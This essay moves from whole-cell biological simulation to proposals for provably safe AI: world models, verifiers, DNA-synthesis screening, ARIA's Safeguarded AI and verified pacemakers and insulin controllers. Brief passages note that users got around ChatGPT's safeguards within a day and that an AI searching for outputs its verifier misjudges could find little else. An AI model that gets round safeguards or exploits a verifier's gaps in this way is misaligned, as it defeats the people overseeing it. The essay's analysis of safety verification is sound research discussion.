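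Suppose a biologist measures how quickly the concentration of a protein falls in growing cells after production stops. If the protein never breaks down and the cells double every 44 minutes, dilution by growth alone halves the concentration in that time. A modeller might enter this rate as the protein's breakdown rate, while another submodel simulates the cell's growth. The simulation would then count dilution twice, and the protein would settle at half its true concentration. The software would report no error, because both rates have the unit "per minute" and both variables have the right names. To find the mistake, someone would have to read how the biologist made the measurement.

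### How coupling fails

Double counting is a particular danger for energy because almost every submodel uses it. A cell uses one ATP to attach an amino acid to the molecule that carries it to a ribosome, and a second to recycle the by-product, so biologists usually count two ATP per attachment. In 2022, Thornburg and colleagues counted only one at the attachment step because their metabolism submodel already included the recycling reaction. Attachment used about 2,500 ATP per second, so counting the second ATP twice would have overstated the cell's ATP use by about 7% of its initial ATP production.

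Processes with very different speeds cause another problem. Suppose a chemical disappears at a rate of three times its current amount per second. After one second, about 5% should remain. A simple one-second step would remove three times as much as the cell contains and leave a negative amount. A hundred steps of a hundredth of a second would leave 4.8%, which is close, but using such short steps for every process would increase the number of rounds from 36,000 to 3.6 million. Modellers often solve fast processes separately or, as in flux-balance analysis, assume that they have already settled. The second option saves time but leaves out anything that happens while they settle. Even with separate methods, one process can delay the rest. According to the Illinois News Bureau, copying the chromosome nearly doubled the running time of the 2026 simulation until the researchers ran it on its own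 graphics processor.

Submodels can also conflict because experimenters measured their parameters under different conditions. An enzyme may work at one speed in a test tube and another in a cell, especially if it normally sits in a membrane. Macklin and colleagues doubted eight enzyme measurements and ran simulations with all 256 combinations of keeping or dropping them. The combinations that best matched experiments always left out the same four. For one of these four, a membrane enzyme, a newer and more sensitive measurement gave a speed about 23 times higher than earlier ones, closer to what the model required. Adjusting parameters until the submodels agree is riskier without such a measurement, because a wrong value in one submodel can compensate for a mistake in another. The simulation may then match normal growth but fail when conditions change.

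The hardest failures to find are interactions that no submodel contains. Shared variables let submodels affect each other only in ways that the modellers have represented. The *M. genitalium* simulation could reveal the link between waiting and copying because both stages depend on a store of building blocks that was already in the shared state. But the modellers had not included the possibility that Nox might replace the missing lpdA enzyme, so the simulation could not show it. A comparison with living cells revealed the gap.

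Totals can also reveal that something is missing. The processes in the *M. genitalium* simulation used only 44.3% of the energy that experiments show growing cells produce. Some of the rest may go to maintenance or to reactions that waste energy. In the 2022 minimal-cell model, concentrations of several chemicals varied more than expected, and Thornburg and colleagues suggested that real cells regulate these concentrations in ways the model omits. Such discrepancies do not identify the missing interaction, and an omission that leaves the measured totals unchanged would produce no discrepancy.

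### Unification or integration?

Karr and colleagues call their result a "unified model", but by the definitions used so far it is an integration. Its 28 submodels run as a single program but still rest on different assumptions, and no common theory replaces them. The integration is close to Mitchell's concrete type because the researchers assembled it for one species.

The simulation also shows that a mechanical rule can do more than Mitchell's account suggests. Within each second, the program adds up the changes from separate submodels, as Wright did for mutation and selection. Causes that interact over a cell's lifetime may be nearly additive over such a short interval. Each round starts from the updated state, so repeating the addition thousands of times produces strong interactions, such as the one between waiting and copying.

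The cycle of sharing, running and updating is a general procedure that a modeller could in principle use for a yeast cell or a lake. This is consistent with Mitchell's claim that no algorithm can integrate models across biology, because the modeller must still supply a list of submodels, a sharing rule and a consistent set of measurements. The *E. coli* researchers reused the general approach from *M. genitalium*, but they had to collect new parameters and substantially change the model, and they still left out more than half of the well-understood genes.

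A reductionist could take more encouragement from the minimal cell. Thornburg and colleagues want to explain life in terms of physics and chemistry, and in 2022 they obtained a realistic doubling time mostly from the rates of individual reactions. But so far, whole-cell modellers have also relied on measurements of whole cells. Macklin and colleagues used the doubling time to correct gene activity, and the 2026 simulation used images of growing cells. A reductionist can reasonably expect later models to rely less on such measurements.

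A stronger test would be to predict the effect of a change that nobody has yet made in a living cell, and the 2022 model provides one such prediction. The designers of the minimal cell had removed the gene for glucokinase, an enzyme that helps cells use sugar. When Thornburg and colleagues put the enzyme back into the model, the simulated cells that had run out of fuel recovered, but the researchers had not yet restored the gene in the real bacterium.

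## What a safety proof needs from a model of biological harm

Whole-cell modellers can compare a simulation with living bacteria and correct it when the two disagree. Some AI researchers propose to use models for the more demanding task of proving mathematically that an AI system will not cause harm, including through outputs whose effects nobody has yet observed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general form of the proposal and gives the screening of synthetic DNA as one example.

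The case for safety proofs begins with the limits of testing. Developers usually try to provoke an AI system into unsafe behaviour and then fix what they find. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. An adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input at once.

### World model, specification and verifier

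A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a tank in which yeast grows, in a room at 20 °C. The specification is that the tank must never exceed 40 °C. The world model is

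T next minute = T + h − 0.1(T − 20)

where T is the temperature now and h is the heating that the AI chooses, in degrees per minute. The last term is the heat that the tank loses to the room. If T is at most 35 and h is at most 1.5, then T a minute later is at most 31.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 35. The same step applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts at or below 35 °C stays there forever. The verifier only has to block any h above 1.5, and nobody needs to understand how the AI makes its choices.

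But the equation leaves out the heat that yeast gives off as it ferments. If the yeast adds 1 degree per minute, the temperature can climb towards 45 °C, and the tank overheats even though the proof contains no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification. They also accept guarantees weaker than a proof of perfect safety, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. Ideally, society would decide collectively how much risk the specification allows.

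### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Applied to an epidemic, their levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | World model | Example for an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design | An AI adviser trained on past outbreaks |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts case counts |
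| 2 | A machine-learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that weighs many possible accounts of transmission |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations in which epidemiologists have checked every term |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws | Equations proved to allow everything that physics allows |
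| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | None, because harm depends on facts about people |

One system can mix levels, with a stronger model of its own sensors, for instance, than of the people it deals with.

Level 3 is the most natural target for biology because many existing models could in principle reach it. But an audit is better at finding errors in a model's terms than at finding missing terms. The early models of Lake Erie, for example, had no term for the mussels that later invaded.

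Level 4 is much more ambitious. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, describes the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". Level 4 relies on sound abstraction, which means using a simpler model whose allowed behaviours include everything the real system, or a more detailed model of it, can do.

For example, suppose a dish holds 100 newly divided bacteria, which need at least 20 minutes to divide again. A detailed model would follow every cell. A simpler model might contain only the rule that there will be between 0 and 800 cells after an hour, because each cell line can divide at most three times. If the specification allows up to 1,000 cells, the simple model can prove that the dish meets it. If the limit is 500, the proof fails even if the real number would have been 300, because a sound abstraction can cause false alarms,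 although it cannot miss a violation.

To test for soundness, a modeller compares two ways of predicting the next step. One is to run the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms, which here means counting the cells. The other is to translate the starting state and then run the simple model. The abstraction is sound if the results the second way allows always include those of the first.

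Ordinary idealisations are not guaranteed to err on the safe side. For the slowly switching gene, the rate equation gives 5 mRNAs per cell, so a verifier that relied on it could prove that no cell has more than 20, even though about 10% of the cells have around 50. The epidemic model with equal susceptibility happened to err on the safe side. It predicted that 80% of the town would catch the disease when the true figure was 50%, so a hospital that planned for the predicted epidemic would have had more beds than it needed. To know the direction of the error, a modeller has to know something about what the model leaves out.

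Level 4 resembles the reductionist's programme, although Dalrymple and colleagues do not present it that way. The translation between models plays the role of Nagel's bridge principles. Before anyone can prove that an epidemic model is a sound abstraction of physics, someone has to specify which arrangements of particles count as an infected person. The requirement is weaker than Nagel's in one respect, because the laws of epidemiology need not follow from physics, and the epidemic model only has to allow everything that physics allows. But a model loose enough to meet this condition may be useless, like one that predicts only that between none and all of a town will be infected.

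### From a molecule to a disease

In the DNA example, an AI "bioengineering agent" decides which sequences a laboratory may make. The specification is to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that could benefit health. For each sequence, the agent must verify that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. The entire description of the world model is "The relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

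A sequence affects health partly through the structure of the proteins it encodes. Researchers can now predict the structure of most single proteins, but not reliably how proteins fit together or how strongly a small molecule binds to them. The effect also depends on how much of each protein a cell makes and how the cell responds, which even CellGemma predicts only in part. It depends too on how the whole body responds, which varies with age and immunity, and on how a disease spreads through a population, which varies with behaviour. Biologists have partial models of all these steps, each with its own domain of validity, but no joint model that runs from a sequence to an epidemic.

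Some of the relevant facts are not biological. Insulin keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose can kill, so a specification that rejected every substance able to harm health would reject insulin. To accept insulin, the specification has to account for doses and intentions, which nobody can read from a sequence.

### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about threats like this are out of reach in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols and rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered bugs in the program, not the landing itself. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the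 risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson also argues that nobody can model the harm from a new sequence precisely enough for a safety proof. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, scientists would have to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. A body has about 36 trillion cells, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell.

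Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting point. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce more than a million petabytes.

A commenter on the essay who favours verified software compares proving a piece of DNA harmless to proving that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. The database proof would need a model of every database the program might reach. That makes it much harder than proving that a program does what its programmers intend, which they can do by writing it in small steps that are easy to check. The commenter thinks the proof about DNA would be much harder still, because biology is far less well understood than software.

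### What supporters reply

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and another co-author of the proposal, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that he and Tegmark want a DNA synthesis machine that provably refuses any sequence without a digital signature from a biosafety authority. The proof would cover the machine's hardware and software. Human experts would still judge the biology, and Omohundro says he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that works out whether arbitrary DNA is dangerous.

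This is a good answer for Omohundro and Tegmark's version, but not for the bioengineering agent, which has to assess the risk of each sequence itself. Dalrymple and colleagues include both ideas, since elsewhere in the paper they suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and they describe such projects as comparatively easy. The two proposals require very different amounts of biological knowledge, and critics and supporters have sometimes been arguing about different ones.

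Omohundro replies, second, that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. No method can verify every program, but programmers can choose to write ones they can verify, just as engineers build reliable bridges by following rules whose limits they understand. This works for machines, such as the yeast tank, whose owner can add a cooling system so that the proof succeeds. But nobody can redesign the human immune system to make it easier to model. Another commenter points out that the rules for bridges assume a designer who wants the bridge to stand, and thinks that someone who wanted it to fall could follow the rules and still succeed.

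The third reply is that physicists already know the laws that matter. Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics accounts for everything in ordinary experience. Nor does a proof always need a simulation. A weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys

m d²x/dt² = −kx

and without friction its total energy E never changes. Since the energy stored in the spring, kx²/2, cannot exceed E, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. If E is 4 and k is 2, that distance is 2, however long the weight swings.

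Conservation laws give similar limits in biology. If a sealed flask contains 1 gram of glucose and no other source of carbon, the bacteria in it cannot gain more than 0.4 grams of carbon, whatever genes they have. But harm to a person is not conserved, and no comparable law limits how ill a gram of bacteria can make someone.

A commenter who doubts Omohundro's conclusion replies that the approximations connecting physics to larger things each apply only to particular problems. Engineers simplify one way for optical fibres and another for friction, and they usually rely on measurements at the larger scale. Someone who knew only quantum theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out the different forms of ice. Mitchell's argument about reduction supports the commenter's view in the case of infections.

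Defenders of the proposal have also suggested a stricter but simpler test for viruses. To rule out infection, a verifier might only have to prove that no protein of the virus can get it into a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. This would not require simulating a body. It is the right kind of simplification because it errs on the safe side, although it would reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. The test would still need very reliable predictions that two proteins will not interact, which current structure prediction does not provide, and it would not cover toxins.

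### Uncertainty inside the model

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and their first answer is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose nobody has measured the heat from the yeast, but biologists are sure that it is at most 0.4 degrees per minute. The verifier can assume the worst case, in which the tank approaches 39 °C, and the proof still holds. If the heat could be as much as 1 degree per minute, the verifier has to lower the limit on h from 1.5 to 1. The limit gets stricter as knowledge gets worse, as a cautious operator would want. This only works if someone has thought to include the yeast's heat in the model, because the verifier has no range to check for a cause that is missing.

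For errors of that kind, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With 1,000 steps, the result is 99% if ε is 0.00001 but only 37% if ε is 0.001.

Finding ε is difficult because, in biology, scientists would have to estimate it mainly by comparing the model's predictions with experiments, so the estimate would have the same weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues see in testing. Suppose a model misjudges one possible output in 100,000. An AI system that isn't searching for the model's errors will rarely produce one of these outputs. But a system that searches for harmful outputs that the verifier will accept could find little else, because the verifier blocks the harmful outputs that the model judges correctly. The error rate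 from ordinary tests would then greatly understate the risk.

Their second answer is that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a dangerous plan needs to work only once and its maker can learn from failed attempts, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves. A system could also cause harm by accident, without an accurate model of anything.

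*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes the general objection most directly. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used tool for testing software and likes formal verification, but thinks the three-part design leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". A developer who has proved a system safe relative to a world model still has to convince everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone could do this for DNA, since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He would rather researchers studied specific threats directly.

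Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps when the model is small, because anyone who reads the equation for the tank can ask about the yeast. It helps less with a model like the one of *E. coli*, whose thousands of parameter values conflicted in ways that only a simulation revealed.

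### ARIA's change of course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

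ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the agency had cancelled the funding competition for a team to develop specialised AI systems for the programme, because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. The agency would instead expand the mathematical tools that such models could use. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet.

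A second programme thesis followed in May 2026. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI* that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's first application is cybersecurity, where earlier projects had produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Later applications are energy, transport and medical devices.

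The thesis is pluralist about the mathematics of world models. Real systems combine continuous change with sudden switches, and chance with fixed rules, and modellers already have separate languages for each. Ammann argues that choosing any one of them would limit what the programme could model. The programme plans to build a common framework in which people and AI agents can write models in many languages and combine them. The framework should also handle uncertainty whether or not the probabilities are known.

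This would go well beyond the software that joins submodels of a cell, but it would not by itself catch conflicts between unwritten assumptions, such as those that cause a simulation to count dilution twice.

For epidemiology and ecology, Ammann has the more modest goal of making models easier to audit and combine, rather than certifying AI systems that act by themselves. This may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A consistency check could reveal, for example, that two submodels assume different half-lives for the same protein. It could not have helped the three epidemic teams that all wrongly assumed equal susceptibility, because their models agreed with each other.

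The thesis lists many possible applications, including epidemic modelling, vaccine supply chains and bioreactor monitoring, but not DNA screening. Although Ammann does not attribute the new priorities to the difficulty of biology, they are close to the critics' recommendation to use formal methods where people can specify the system precisely.

### When proofs become cheap

In 2024, producing the proofs was also a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple guarantees about software took a lot of highly specialised labour, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. AI has since taken over a large share of that labour.

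In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but mathematicians expected it would take years to rewrite it so that a computer could check every step. Dozens of AI agents completed the rewrite in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

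Two months later, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* how 1,000 agents reproduced the result with more general tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that formalising the proof took 30 hours, down from the original 11 days. The length of a proof is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was when Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds wrote.

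But their objections were mainly about models, and Fermat's theorem needs no model of the world. Its statement fits on one line, and a program confirmed that the statement in the new proof matched the one in Lean's standard library. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result and everything about what formalisation can now do.

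A proof about biological harm would have no agreed statement of what to prove, and it would depend on thousands of measured quantities. A perfect prover using the published values for *E. coli* could show that the bacterium takes 125 minutes to double, when real cells take 44. Contradictory assumptions would be worse, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. If one part of a world model set a protein's half-life at two minutes and another set it at ten hours, a prover could validly conclude that every sequence is safe, and also that none is. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

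AI can help with modelling too. It can collect values from thousands of papers, write candidate models and look for contradictions or surprising consequences. But a model of disease, unlike a proof, often needs new facts about the world. Faster reasoning could not have replaced the laboratory measurements that the *E. coli* researchers needed to confirm what their simulation implied about protein half-lives.

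Suppose a verified system for some biological task would take ten years of modelling and experiments, followed by ten years of proof. If AI cuts the proof to a week, the total falls from twenty years to about ten, and making the proof faster still would save almost nothing. But for a synthesis machine that must refuse unsigned orders, most of the work is specifying and verifying hardware and software, so faster proofs could make the machine practical much sooner. The bioengineering agent would still lack a reliable model of how molecules cause disease.

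## Verifying safety against several partial models

For most biological harms, no single model covers the whole path from an AI system's output to an injured person. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system leaves some room for this because it permits a set of world models or a probability distribution over several. But neither they nor the philosophers who write about integration seem to have asked what a proof against several partial models of a living system would be worth. The analysis below is therefore original, although the medical devices it discusses come from published research.

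A verifier with several partial models could require a proof in each, or join them through explicit contracts. It could also replace them with one loose model that allows everything the real system might do, or prove only a narrower claim that one trusted model covers.

### Proving the property in every model

Suppose a verifier has several models of one system and nobody knows which is right. It can check a proposed action against each model and approve the action only if it meets the specification in all of them. An approved action is then safe if at least one model is right about its effects.

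A forecast ensemble instead averages its models' predictions. Suppose three models put the probability of harm from an action at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.2, and the specification allows at most 0.05. Biologists who gave the models weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would calculate an average of about 0.021 and approve the action. A verifier that requires every model to meet the limit would reject it. The stricter rule protects against badly chosen weights, but it also lets any single model block approval, so the verifier approves fewer actions as modellers add models, including poor ones.

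The rule fails when every model in the set is wrong. Consider again the yeast tank, which must stay below 40 °C and settles at 20 + 10 × (total heating per minute). Suppose the yeast adds 0.6 degrees per minute and the motor of a stirrer adds another 0.6. One engineer's model includes the yeast but not the motor, and another's includes the motor but not the yeast. If the AI system's own heating is at most 1.3 degrees per minute, both models give a maximum of

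20 + 10 × (1.3 + 0.6) = 39 °C

and the verifier approves. The real tank has both sources of heat and can reach 45 °C.

Each model is right about the cause it includes, but their agreement doesn't establish safety, because both leave out how the causes act together. Levins's test of robust results has the same limit, since it cannot detect what all the models leave out. The verifier would need a model that includes this interaction, and building it would require integrating the two models, which checking them separately was supposed to avoid.

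### Joining submodels by contract

A contract guarantees that a submodel's output will fall within a given range as long as its inputs stay within the submodel's domain of validity. To join two submodels, a verifier proves that the first one's guaranteed range lies within the second one's domain. This is close to integration in Mitchell's sense, because the submodels remain separate but are used together on one case.

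For example, the tank model that includes only the yeast's heat guarantees a temperature of at most 39 °C. Suppose a biologist also has a model of how fast the yeast grows, tested only up to 35 °C. The tank model doesn't rule out temperatures above that limit, so the verifier can prove nothing about growth. If the engineer lowers the limit on heating to 0.9 degrees per minute, the tank model guarantees at most 35 °C and the contract holds. Contracts like this could have exposed some of the conflicts in whole-cell simulations, such as enzyme speeds that experimenters had measured in the wrong conditions, if someone had recorded those conditions.

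Living systems complicate the method because their parts affect each other in loops. If the yeast's heat output and the temperature depend on each other, each contract requires what the other guarantees, and a careless proof would be circular. A verifier can avoid this by showing that both conditions hold at the start and that neither can be the first to fail.

Engineers can also check the conditions while a system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how designers can turn a formally stated property into a monitor, a program that checks for violations. They have to decide which variables the monitor can observe, how much history it must keep and how it should represent uncertainty. They also have to set some of its thresholds through testing, because they cannot get them from the formal model alone. A monitor for the tank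 needs only a thermometer, but many conditions inside a human body have no equivalent sensor.

### Adding and multiplying error rates

Biological contracts will rarely be certain, so each one needs a limit on how often it fails. Suppose three submodels fail with probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 in a given use. If any one failure could cause harm, the joint limit is their sum:

0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08

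This holds however the failures are related. If they are independent and occur at exactly these rates, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.078. That would be far too high for a dangerous decision. Over ten independent uses, the chance that nothing fails is about 44%.

Multiplying the three numbers gives a much lower figure, 0.00001, but this is the right figure only if harm requires all three submodels to fail and the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues use this rule for redundant parts, such as a car's separate sensors for detecting objects. The links in a chain from a DNA sequence to a disease are not redundant, because each depends on the one before.

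Even models that back each other up may depend on the same data. Suppose a shared dataset has a 0.005 probability of containing an error that makes all three models fail. The probability of joint failure is then at least 0.005, which is 500 times the product of the three individual failure probabilities. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the lowest guaranteed upper limit on the probability of joint failure is the smallest of those three probabilities, 0.01.

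Long plans raise a similar problem. An error probability of 0.001 per step leaves a proof over 1,000 steps with only about 37% confidence, assuming that the risk at each step is the same whatever happened before. If the model is instead either right throughout or wrong throughout, the confidence is 99.9%. If exactly one step in every thousand goes wrong, at random, the confidence is zero. The error rate per step is the same in all three cases, so it does not by itself determine how far to trust the plan. Errors in biological models are often persistent, because a missing cause stays missing. Confidence then depends mainly on whether the model lacks something that matters, which a thousand tests in similar conditions may not reveal.

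None of these calculations covers an interaction that is missing from every submodel. Suppose engineers find that the yeast adds 0.4 degrees per minute in a still tank and that the stirrer's motor adds 0.2. Both measurements are exact, so each submodel has an error rate of zero. With heating of at most 1.3, the joined model gives a maximum of 39 °C. But stirring also supplies the yeast with more oxygen, and the yeast then gives off 1.0 degree per minute instead of 0.4. At full heating the tank reaches

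20 + 10 × (1.3 + 1.0 + 0.2) = 45 °C

The sum and product of the two error rates are both zero, yet the tank overheats every time. If the engineers had listed "unstirred" as a condition of the yeast submodel, the contract would have failed and revealed the problem. But engineers who don't know that stirring matters have no reason to list that condition, and they would have to run the whole tank to find out.

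### Pacemakers and a random heart

A sound abstraction covers interactions that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within the behaviors the model allows. However, it may allow so many behaviors that the verifier can't prove anything useful.

Research on pacemakers shows that the method can work for a living organ. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in the right atrium, an upper chamber of the heart, and another in the right ventricle, a lower chamber. Each wire can both detect and trigger a beat. If the device senses no beat before a deadline, it sends a pulse.

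In 2012, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled a dual chamber pacemaker from descriptions published by the manufacturer Boston Scientific (*Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*). They connected this model to a "random heart model" that contains almost no biology. After each beat in a chamber, the next natural beat can come immediately, at any later time, or never.

The researchers then used UPPAAL, a program that checks every possible sequence of events in a model of this kind, to prove two properties. One is that the ventricle never goes more than 1,000 milliseconds without a beat or pulse, which keeps the rate at 60 per minute or above. The other is that the device never sends a pulse to the ventricle less than 400 milliseconds after the last beat or pulse there, so it cannot drive the heart faster than 150 beats per minute.

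These results hold for any heart disease that affects the timing of beats, because the model allows beats at any time. Both properties can be proved because they depend on the device's own timers. A pacemaker can always end a long pause by sending a pulse. However, the proof counts that pulse as a beat, so it does not cover a heart that fails to respond.

Checking more demanding properties requires a more realistic heart model. In endless-loop tachycardia, for example, the pacemaker itself causes a dangerously fast rhythm. An early beat in the ventricle sends a signal backwards to the atrium. The pacemaker detects this as a normal atrial beat and sends a pulse to the ventricle, which also travels backwards, and the cycle repeats. The random heart model can produce this pattern, but it can also produce the same pattern when the atrium beats fast by itself, so checking with UPPAAL cannot distinguish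 a fault from a harmless event.

To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues restricted the random model to healthy hearts, in which both chambers beat slowly when left alone. UPPAAL then found no endless loop, because the restricted model had no path for a signal to travel from the ventricle back to the atrium. When they added the path, the loop appeared. They noticed the omission because doctors already knew about this fault. If the fault had been unknown, they might have taken the result as evidence of safety.

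In *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* (2013), Jiang, Pajic and colleagues replaced such improvised changes with a series of heart models. The most detailed represents small regions of tissue, each of which needs time to recover after it conducts a signal. The least detailed is the random heart. Each simpler model is a sound abstraction of the next more detailed one, so if the verifier proves that something never happens in a simple model, it also never happens in the more detailed ones.

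The verifier starts with the simplest model. When it finds a violation, the researchers check whether a more detailed heart model could also produce it. One apparent violation arose because a model let every fast atrial beat reach the ventricle. In a real heart, the tissue between the chambers would have blocked some of those beats. When the researchers added that tissue to the model, the false alarm disappeared. They also checked the two rate limits for all 8,000 combinations of settings that a doctor could program, whereas the 2012 study had checked only one combination.

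The most useful result came from adding a mode switch to a pacemaker that had already passed verification. When the atria beat abnormally fast, a dual-chamber pacemaker can pass the rhythm on to the ventricles, so manufacturers include a switch that makes the device stop following the atria until they slow down. Adding it caused the pacemaker to violate its lower rate limit of 60 beats per minute. When the device switched back to normal, a different timer took over, and with the usual settings this could delay the next pulse by up to 150 milliseconds. The gap could then reach 1,150 milliseconds, or about 52 beats per minute.

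Sometimes the mode switch also failed to start. After each beat in the ventricle, the device briefly ignores the atrium to filter out noise. If the atrium beats every 200 milliseconds and the device misses one beat this way, it registers a gap of 400 milliseconds. That is longer than its 350-millisecond threshold for a fast rhythm, so it counts the rhythm as slow. UPPAAL could find the problem because the model included both the filter and the mode switch, neither of which is faulty by itself.

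The researchers did not have the manufacturer's code and did not confirm that a real pacemaker had either fault. Jiang and colleagues write that the proved properties carry over to the real heart, but their proofs relate one model to another. Extending them to a living heart requires assuming that the most detailed model allows everything a heart can do, which is a claim about physiology. This assumption hardly matters for the two basic rate limits, since the random heart excludes no timing, but it matters for any result that depends on a restricted model.

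Chen (2014) extended the 2012 study. Jiang and colleagues describe a related heart model from the same group, in which voltages change continuously. They doubt that the extra detail is worth the computing it needs, because a pacemaker senses only when tissue activates. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) points out that when a model allows behavior a real heart can't produce, researchers have to check every problem they find against a more concrete model. *Automated Closed-Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers using Abstraction Trees* (2016) automates part of this work. Its software searches a tree of heart models for the most concrete version of each violation, and medical experts then judge whether it could really happen.

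### Insulin controllers and simulated patients

Research on insulin pumps combines contracts with tests on many models. In type 1 diabetes the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that calculates how much insulin to deliver. Too much insulin can cause a coma or death, so developers test new programs on simulated patients before trying them on people.

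The standard simulator comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of these control programs. It combines equations for glucose, digestion and insulin with models of sensor and pump errors. Its virtual patients are 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose parameters the developers drew from distributions that describe real patients. Since 2008, six control programs have gone on to clinical use, two of them with clearance in both the United States and Europe.

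Testing a program on 300 virtual patients is similar to requiring safety in every model of a set, except that it samples the possibilities instead of proving safety for all of them. If the program keeps 300 randomly chosen patients safe, we can be 95% confident that it would fail for less than about 1% of the simulated population, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A thousand successful runs would lower that limit to about 0.3%. Such runs take little computing time; *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that checked 1,000 simulated days of insulin control in 4.3 minutes.

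But all the virtual patients share the same equations, so more runs cannot reveal an error in them. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a meal in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator had the same effect on glucose at breakfast as at dinner. Real people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, so a program could have done well with every virtual patient and still given real patients the wrong dose each morning. The 2017 version added this daily variation. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the improvement as extending the simulator's "domain of validity" from single meals to several.

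The review *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients. Simulation is more reliable for ruling programs out. A program that fails on virtual patients needs more work, and one that succeeds is ready for a cautious clinical trial.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, went further and proved that a control program is safe in a simpler model. Its three variables are the amount of glucose in the blood, the amount of insulin in the blood, and insulin's delayed effect on the body. The researchers assumed only that each patient's values lie within known ranges and that meals add glucose no faster than a known limit. The specification requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

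The proof is a chain of contracts. The program keeps insulin in the blood close to a target. As long as it does, insulin's effect on the body stays close to its own target, and glucose then cannot cross either limit. For each variable, the researchers suppose that it reaches its limit for the first time and show that it would already have to be moving back.

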